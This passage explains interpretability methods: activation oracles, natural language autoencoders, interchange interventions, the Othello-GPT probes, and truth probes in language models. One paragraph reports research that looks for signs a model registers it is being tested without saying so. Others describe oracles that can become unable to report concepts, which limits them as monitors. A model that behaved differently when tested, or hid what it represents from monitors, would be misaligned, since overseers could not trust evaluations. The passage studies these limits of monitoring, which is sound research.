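Newer methods skip the list of features and have a language model describe an activation vector directly. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which announces one such method, says that the outputs of sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs "don't speak for themselves". How the model learned to write its description matters, even though a sentence in English seems to solve this problem.

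*Activation Oracles* (2025) describes oracles, which are models that answer questions about another model's activations. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) applies the method to image generators and explains how it works. The researcher gives the oracle a question preceded by placeholder tokens, and mixes the activations under study into the oracle's internal vectors at the placeholder positions. Training on many examples of activations, questions and correct answers makes the oracle more likely to produce the correct answers.

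Researchers judge an oracle's reliability by its accuracy on questions whose answers they already know. In one test, a model had learned to hint at a secret word without stating it. The oracles had to name the word from that model's activations, although their training had included no activations from models altered in this way. *Activation Oracles* reports that the oracles could generalise to questions very different from those in their training.

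An oracle is still a very powerful probe, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model under study uses the information. The oracle may have relied partly on its own knowledge of language. The question also limits the answer, since an oracle asked about a conversation's style will probably describe a style even if the activations have more to do with something else.

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that oracles trained further on activations from models with secret words can become unable to report particular concepts. If such an oracle doesn't mention a concept, the concept may still be present in the activations.

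### Descriptions that only need to identify

Natural language autoencoders don't need known answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model under study. The first receives an activation vector in place of a word's vector and writes a short description. The second tries to rebuild the activation vector from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt vector is to the original, the more reward the first copy receives.

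Both copies first get some training on summaries, written by Claude, of the text that came before each activation. A penalty then discourages the first copy from drifting too far from the style of these summaries. Without these measures, the pair could develop a private code. The first copy might write "river" whenever an activation had to do with Texas, and the second might learn to turn "river" into the right vector, so the reconstruction would be excellent even though the description was false.

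Šekrst and Geld argue from this possibility that, in general, successful reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify a vector, not that it truthfully explains what the vector does. The initial training and the penalty keep the descriptions readable, but neither is a test of whether they are true. The vocabulary also comes partly from Claude's summaries, so the labels don't come from the activations alone.

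For three Claude models, the rebuilt vectors captured about 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the originals. Even at 80 per cent, the missing 20 per cent could include all of a property that accounts for as little variance as Lampinen's hard property. The autoencoders were also applied to only one layer, about two-thirds of the way through each model, so a description can omit something that is clear in another layer.

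Other evidence confirms that a method can identify an activation without describing it well. Chalnev, who developed a similar method independently, found that its descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), however, linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions became more informative during training, but *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) points out that the descriptions also made false claims about the input text at a rate that training didn't reduce.

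*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses tests that don't depend on reconstruction. One test uses English essays by people who each have one of nine native languages. The researchers ask a language model to name the writer's native language, either from the essay or from descriptions of a few activations that the essay produced. If the model does better with the descriptions, they contain information that was missing from its answers based on the essay. The researchers know each writer's native language, so a fluent but false description doesn't improve the score.

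Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked descriptions by changing the model's behaviour. Partway through a rhyming couplet, one description indicated that the model was going to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, turned both versions into vectors and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. This is better evidence for the word "rabbit" than reconstruction alone, because it connects the description to the model's behaviour.

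A description of what a model believes is harder to check. Anthropic's researchers used the method to look for signs that a model registers that it is being tested but doesn't say so. The signs changed as expected when the researchers compared tests with real use, steered the activations or made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use. But in all three cases, a state that represented artificial prompts, or the typical format of a benchmark, would have responded in the same way as one that represented the belief *this is a test*.

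## Can interventions single out one content?

Anthropic's checks for test awareness varied the model's situation, but the rival labels predicted the same results. An intervention is more informative when rival hypotheses predict different outputs. Researchers design such tests with interchange interventions and use the theory of causal abstraction to work out what a successful test establishes.

### Swapping a state between two runs

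Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. It might compute S = a + b and then add c, or compute T = b + c and then add a. Both procedures give the same answer for every input, so we can't tell them apart from the network's ordinary behaviour.

To test the first hypothesis, we choose some units that might carry S. We run the network on a source input, say (4, 5, 9), and record the activations of those units. Then we run it on a base input, (1, 2, 3), which normally gives an output of 6, but replace the units' activations with the recorded ones. If the units carry S, its value is now 4 + 5 = 9 and c is still 3, so the output should be 12. If they carry T, its value is now 5 + 9 = 14 and a is still 1, so the output should be 15. If the output is still 6, the network isn't using these units for either sum.

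We repeat this with many pairs of inputs and count how often the network and the hypothesised algorithm give the same output after a swap. This share is called the interchange intervention accuracy, and *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses it to measure how faithful an algorithm is to a network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the general theory, in which an algorithm is an abstraction of a network if changing the network's states has the same effect as making the corresponding changes to the algorithm's variables. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) adds that, for large models, researchers can usually hope for only an approximate match.

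The strictest version of the theory gives each variable its own group of units. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that without this assignment, we may know that the network and the algorithm agree under interventions but not where the network represents each variable. Since networks often spread a variable over many units, researchers may apply a change of coordinates, called an alignment map, before they make the swap. In distributed alignment search, they train a rotation matrix R, swap the first few entries of Rh between the two runs, and rotate the result back.

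Even with perfect accuracy, we can describe the variable in more than one way. If the units carry S, we could also say that they carry 2S and that the next step halves it before adding c. Every swap would give the same result under either description. We can learn from the experiment which inputs the state combines and what later steps do with it, but we can still rename its values one for one. Research on a network that plays Othello shows that the choice of names can matter a great deal.

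### Black and white, or mine and yours

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only lists of the squares played, with no board, colours or rules. On new games, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time. When the researchers removed all games with one of the four opening moves from the training data, the rate was 0.02 per cent, so the network can't simply have memorised the games.

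Li and colleagues suspected that the network worked out the board position from the moves and then used it to find legal moves. They trained probes to predict whether each tile was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time, only a little better than on an untrained network. Probes with a ReLU layer had an error rate of 1.7 per cent on the trained network, compared with over 25 per cent on the untrained one. The researchers concluded that if the network represented the board, it didn't do so in a simple linear form.

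In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed the labels and trained linear probes to predict whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours").

| Labels | Probe | Best accuracy in any layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 75.0% |
| Black, white, empty | Non-linear | 98.7% |
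| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | 99.6% |

The arithmetic of the two codes explains the difference. Let b be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let t be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. The code for ownership is then

m = b × t,

which is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". To recover the colour, a probe has to compute b = m × t. No weighted sum of m and t can do this, because black discs have the values (1, 1) and (−1, −1) while white discs have (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A probe with a ReLU layer can, so it can recover the colours from a network that represents only ownership and whose turn it is.

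*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) notes that ownership is also the more natural code for the task, because the rules for legal moves depend only on which discs are the player's own. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and found that they learned very similar features of the board, so learning the board isn't limited to one network.

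Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compared the probes with a baseline that labels each disc by who placed it and ignores flips. The baseline classified 80 per cent of tiles correctly by colour, compared with 74 per cent for a linear colour probe. For ownership, the baseline reached 81 per cent and the linear probe 99 per cent. The ownership probe's accuracy is therefore evidence that the network keeps track of flips, but the linear colour probe's accuracy is not.

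### Editing the board

Li and colleagues edited the network's activations to test whether it uses the board. They took an unfinished game with board B and chose a board B′ that differed in one tile. They adjusted the activations until the probe decoded B′ from them, and repeated the adjustment at each later layer. If the network uses the board to find legal moves, it should now predict the moves that are legal on B′.

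Nanda and colleagues made the same kind of edit by adding a multiple of the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction at every layer. They scored both methods by counting wrongly predicted moves and missed legal moves. If B′ has three legal moves and the network's top three include only two of them, that counts as two errors. For flipped discs, the network made 2.72 errors per test without an edit, 0.12 with the non-linear colour probe and 0.10 with the linear directions. For erased discs, it made 2.73 errors without an edit, 0.11 with the non-linear probe and 0.02 with the linear directions.

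This is strong evidence that the network can use information about the board. But the two methods worked about equally well for flipped discs, so we can't use their success rates to decide whether the content is *black* or *mine*. When Black is about to move, changing a disc from white to black is the same edit as changing it from "yours" to "mine". We can tell the labels apart only by adding the same vector on both players' turns. A vector for *black* should make the tile black each time, while a vector for *mine* should make it black on Black's turn and white on White's. The linear directions follow the second pattern, so *mine* is the better label for them. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend only to one's own moves, or only to the opponent's, which fits this label.

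Describing the activations in terms of colour isn't a mistake, though, because they do determine the colour of every disc. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions", since colours seem natural to a human player. They also imagine a network that calculates gravitational force and has a unit whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects, so the activation is 9 when the objects are 3 metres apart. We could call this a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, and no swap would give us a reason to prefer either description.

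Another rival label describes the moves rather than the board. Leaving aside passes and the four starting discs, a disc belongs to the player about to move exactly when it was last placed or flipped an even number of turns ago. *Mine* and *last changed an even number of turns ago* therefore coincide in every legal game. However, no legal game could reach some of the edited boards in Li and colleagues' tests, and the network still predicted moves that were legal on them. This favours a content about the board over one about the whole sequence of moves, because no legal sequence produces these boards. It doesn't rule out a content about when each individual tile last changed.

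### A pathway that the network doesn't normally use

An intervention can produce the right output through a pathway that has no role in the network's ordinary behaviour. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda illustrated this with a tiny network that copies a number x. Its three hidden units have the activations (x, 0, x), and their weights on the output are (0, 2, 1). The output is therefore

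0 × x + 2 × 0 + 1 × x = x.

The first unit carries x but has no effect, and the second would have an effect but is never active. Only the third both carries x and has an effect.

Suppose that the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. The hidden vectors are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). We now swap the component along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the two idle units. Its value is 1/√2 for the base and 5/√2 for the source, so the swap adds

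(4/√2) × (1, 1, 0)/√2 = (2, 2, 0)

to the base vector. The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. The swap changes the output exactly as if this direction were how the network represents x, even though the third unit still has its old value. The swap used the difference in the first unit to switch on the second.

We can detect this problem by copying both idle units in full, which changes the hidden vector to (5, 0, 1) but leaves the output at 1. If copying both units doesn't change the output but copying one combination of them has the full effect, that combination probably works through an unused pathway. We can also check whether the edited activations resemble any that the network normally produces. The vector (3, 2, 1) doesn't, because the second entry is zero for every input in the unedited network.

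Makelov and colleagues reported similar cases in language models and called them interpretability illusions. In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues argued that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under the technical definition, and that the cases found in practice were artefacts of how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. Their reply matters most for large networks. We know that the second unit in the tiny network is never active, but a pathway in a language model that seems idle on the researcher's prompts may be important on others. When a pathway seems unused, it is therefore worth testing more inputs before rejecting a label.

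*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that the problem also occurs in networks that weren't specially constructed. It found that linear alignment maps can link a network's causally unrelated features so that together they imitate a hypothesised variable. In one case, the subject's gender controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. A researcher who checked only the swaps' accuracy might have labelled the resulting feature *number*. Simple rotations failed to find meaningful representations in tasks that needed more flexible maps, but those maps were also more likely to find spurious pathways.

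### When the map does the work

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, if there is no limit on how flexible the map can be, researchers can match any neural network perfectly to any algorithm that computes the same outputs. The proof relies on fairly weak assumptions, including that different inputs produce different hidden vectors and that the later layers can produce each possible output from some hidden vector.

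The first assumption means that a hidden vector identifies its input. A powerful enough map can therefore recover the input and calculate whatever variables the algorithm requires, whether or not the network calculates them. After a swap, the second assumption lets the map select a hidden vector that makes the network produce the required output. In our example of three numbers, one map could find S in the network and another could find T. Both would give perfect accuracy because the maps themselves would do the additions.

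Sutter and colleagues confirmed this in experiments. One task was to judge whether two pairs of items were both matched or both unmatched, rather than one of each. Non-linear maps reached over 80 per cent accuracy on this task for networks with random weights. Another task, which Sun and Toneva also used, was to name the recipient of a gift. On that task, the maps reached 100 per cent accuracy for randomly initialised language models and were nearly perfect for the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do the task.

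One response is to allow only linear maps, which avoids the general result. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that no pretrained large language model was then known to use a non-linear representation of a causal variable. But it also describes small recurrent networks that learn to repeat a sequence of symbols and have clearly non-linear "onion" representations. Researchers who allowed only linear maps would miss a variable represented this way.

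The Othello network shows another weakness of this response. A linear map can recover ownership but not colour, so the rule selects *mine* over *black*. That is the right result if later layers also read the state linearly. But the researcher still has to choose the candidate variables, and can often make a non-linear representation linear by choosing a different variable, for example by switching between distance and squared distance.

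Another response is to prefer simpler maps. Sutter and colleagues found that the maps needed for perfect accuracy on the gift task became simpler as language models trained. This suggests that training puts something in the network that the map would otherwise have to supply. Sutter and colleagues argue that there is no principled way to weigh a map's simplicity against its accuracy, but we can still compare networks. A map's accuracy on the trained network is evidence about what the network learned if maps of the same complexity do badly on random networks, but it is no evidence about content if they do equally well there.

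Sun and Toneva also argue that a network must align with any algorithm it implements, but that alignment doesn't guarantee that the network implements the algorithm. They cite Maxime Méloux and colleagues, who found that one algorithm can match several circuits and one circuit can match several algorithms.

### Signals that nobody tested

Researchers can intervene only on signals they have already found, and a strong enough intervention can make one signal seem to explain the whole result. Suppose a network answers "yes" when s + t is above zero, where s is always +1 or −1 and t is always +2 or −2. The sum always has the same sign as t, so s never affects the answer. But if we set s to 10 or −10, the answer depends only on s. A researcher who knew only about s would conclude that it controls the answer. Switching s between its normal values of −1 and +1 would show that it doesn't.

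*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers held the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the feature has a powerful effect related to the bridge, but not that it normally has any role in how the model describes itself.

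Othello-GPT has a less extreme version of this problem. Nanda and colleagues expected the network to compute the board before the legal moves. But from about the middle of the game, the correct moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board, and more often towards the end. The network may use a simpler method for late positions, when most tiles are full and an empty one is more likely to be a legal move. Edits to the network's representation of the board still worked in the second half of the game, reducing the errors from 1.99 to 0.11. This representation can therefore control the network's predictions even in positions where the network might have found the same moves without it.

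The edits also changed all eight layers at once. *MetaOthello* (2026), which repeats this method, notes that it makes the effect as strong as possible but may intervene too much. Nanda and colleagues found that they had to edit enough layers for the change to work, perhaps because later layers could still use unedited information from earlier ones or because the network repaired the change. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) defends the method by comparing the network's activations to scratch paper that several layers gradually write the board on and several layers read. We may then need to edit more than one layer to control the board, and in Li and colleagues' experiments even editing a single layer had some effect.

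This justifies editing several layers, but it doesn't show that the board is the only cause of the predictions. To look for other causes, we could delete the information about the board and see how many late moves the network still gets right. If it got most of them right, we would know there is another signal.

### Do truth probes find truth?

The same problems arise for claims about what a language model takes to be true. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell true statements from false ones and described this as extracting the model's beliefs. Collin Burns and colleagues found directions without labelled examples by looking for one that gives a statement and its negation opposite values, as truth does.

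The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that the supervised probes often failed on new kinds of statement, such as negations of their training statements. They also objected that properties other than truth can give a statement and its negation opposite values, as *what most people would accept* usually does. As Williams and colleagues explain, Levinstein and Herrmann held that a state is a belief only if it causes behaviour appropriate to its content, a condition close to Harding's requirement of use. In later work they proposed four standards for belief, which a model's states can meet to varying degrees. The states should be accurate, be coherent with one another, work the same way across subjects, and affect what the model does.

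Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark responded with new sets of simple statements, including negated ones. They shifted activations along their truth directions and found that this could make a model treat false statements as true and true ones as false. Garg compared their published probes with classifiers that used only the wording of the statements. Both were trained on one set of statements and tested on another, where chance accuracy was 50 per cent.

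| Training statements | Test statements | Wording only | Probe, 13B model | Probe, 70B model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0% | 7% | 55% |
| Cities | Negated cities | 35% | 75% | 37% |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish–English translations | 49% | 97% | 97% |
| Cities and negated cities | Negated translations | 50% | 96% | 99% |

The first row suggests how a truth probe can learn the wrong property. If all the training statements have the form "x is larger than y", the true ones are exactly those in which the first number is larger. For "x is smaller than y", *true* and *the first number is larger* are opposites. The probe for the smaller model got 93 per cent of these statements wrong, as we would expect if it had learned mainly *the first number is larger*. When the training set contains both forms, only *true* fits all of it, and the probes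 transfer well even to statements about translation.

Garg measures this success as the share of the available improvement over wording that the probe achieves. For the translations, it is

(0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.94.

A classifier given only the wording of the "larger than" statements scored 99 per cent when it was trained and tested on that set alone. A probe's high score on that set is therefore very weak evidence that the model represents truth.

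The negated translations also help rule out *likely text*. After "Paris is not in", a model may well find "France" more likely than "Japan", because Paris and France often occur together. A probe that tracked likely text would tend to get negated statements backwards. The probes in the last row got nearly all of them right, so *likely text* is a poor label for what those probes track.

These results are good evidence that the models have a direction that tracks truth across several kinds of simple statement. They are weaker evidence that the direction represents *true* rather than *widely accepted*, because most people aren't mistaken about where cities are or what common Spanish words mean. Marks and Tegmark's interventions don't settle this either, because increasing a state that represented what people accept could make a model answer "true". Such a state could also pass Levinstein and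 Herrmann's test for use, since training on text rewards keeping track of what people write. Laubrock's results with base models show that not all models use what such probes find.

### Inputs on which two contents disagree

To separate two contents, we need an input or an intervention for which they imply different results. Beckmann and Queloz describe how Anthropic's researchers did this for the Golden Gate Bridge feature. The feature was active for descriptions of the bridge in several languages and for pictures of it, so its content isn't a particular string of words. But its content could still have been *bridge* or *famous landmark*. The researchers checked what else activated the feature and found that only the Golden Gate Bridge activated it most strongly, though similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks could activate it more weakly.

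The table lists tests for some of the pairs of contents we have considered.

| Rival contents | Test | Result if the first is right | Result if the second is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *dog* or *fur* | Show the network a hairless dog | Unit is active | Unit is inactive |
| *mine* or *black* | Add the vector when White is about to move | Network treats the tile as white | Network treats the tile as black |
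| *true* or *likely text* | Read "Paris is not in France" | Probe gives "false" | Probe may give "true" |
| *true* or *widely accepted* | Read a popular belief that the model can correct | Probe gives "false" | Probe gives "true" |

The condition in the last row matters because a model may have learned a popular mistake. A state that represents truth may then misrepresent the claim as true, and the two contents would predict the same result. We therefore need false beliefs that most people hold but that the model rejects when we ask it carefully. Similarly, when the dog unit fires on a fur coat, it may be misrepresenting the coat as a dog.

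If a photograph of a fur coat activates the dog unit, we can learn more about the mistake by copying the unit's activation into a run on a picture of a bare room. If the later layers then raise the scores for several breeds of dog but not for fur coats, the activation functions as a sign of a dog in those layers. If they raise the scores for both, *fur* becomes more plausible. We should keep the activation within its normal range, copy neighbouring units as well to check for an unused pathway, and repeat the test on a network with random weights.

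Some pairs of hypotheses will pass every available test together. Joshi and colleagues call the hypotheses that the evidence can't tell apart an equivalence class. They compare such hypotheses to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Weighing or looking at the filings wouldn't reveal the difference, but a magnet would. Similarly, if sentiment and topic always change together in our examples, a method that learns from those changes can't separate the two. We may be able to write new examples in which only one changes. For *mine* and *last changed an even number of turns ago*, we can't do this with ordinary legal games, because the rules of Othello guarantee that the two agree.
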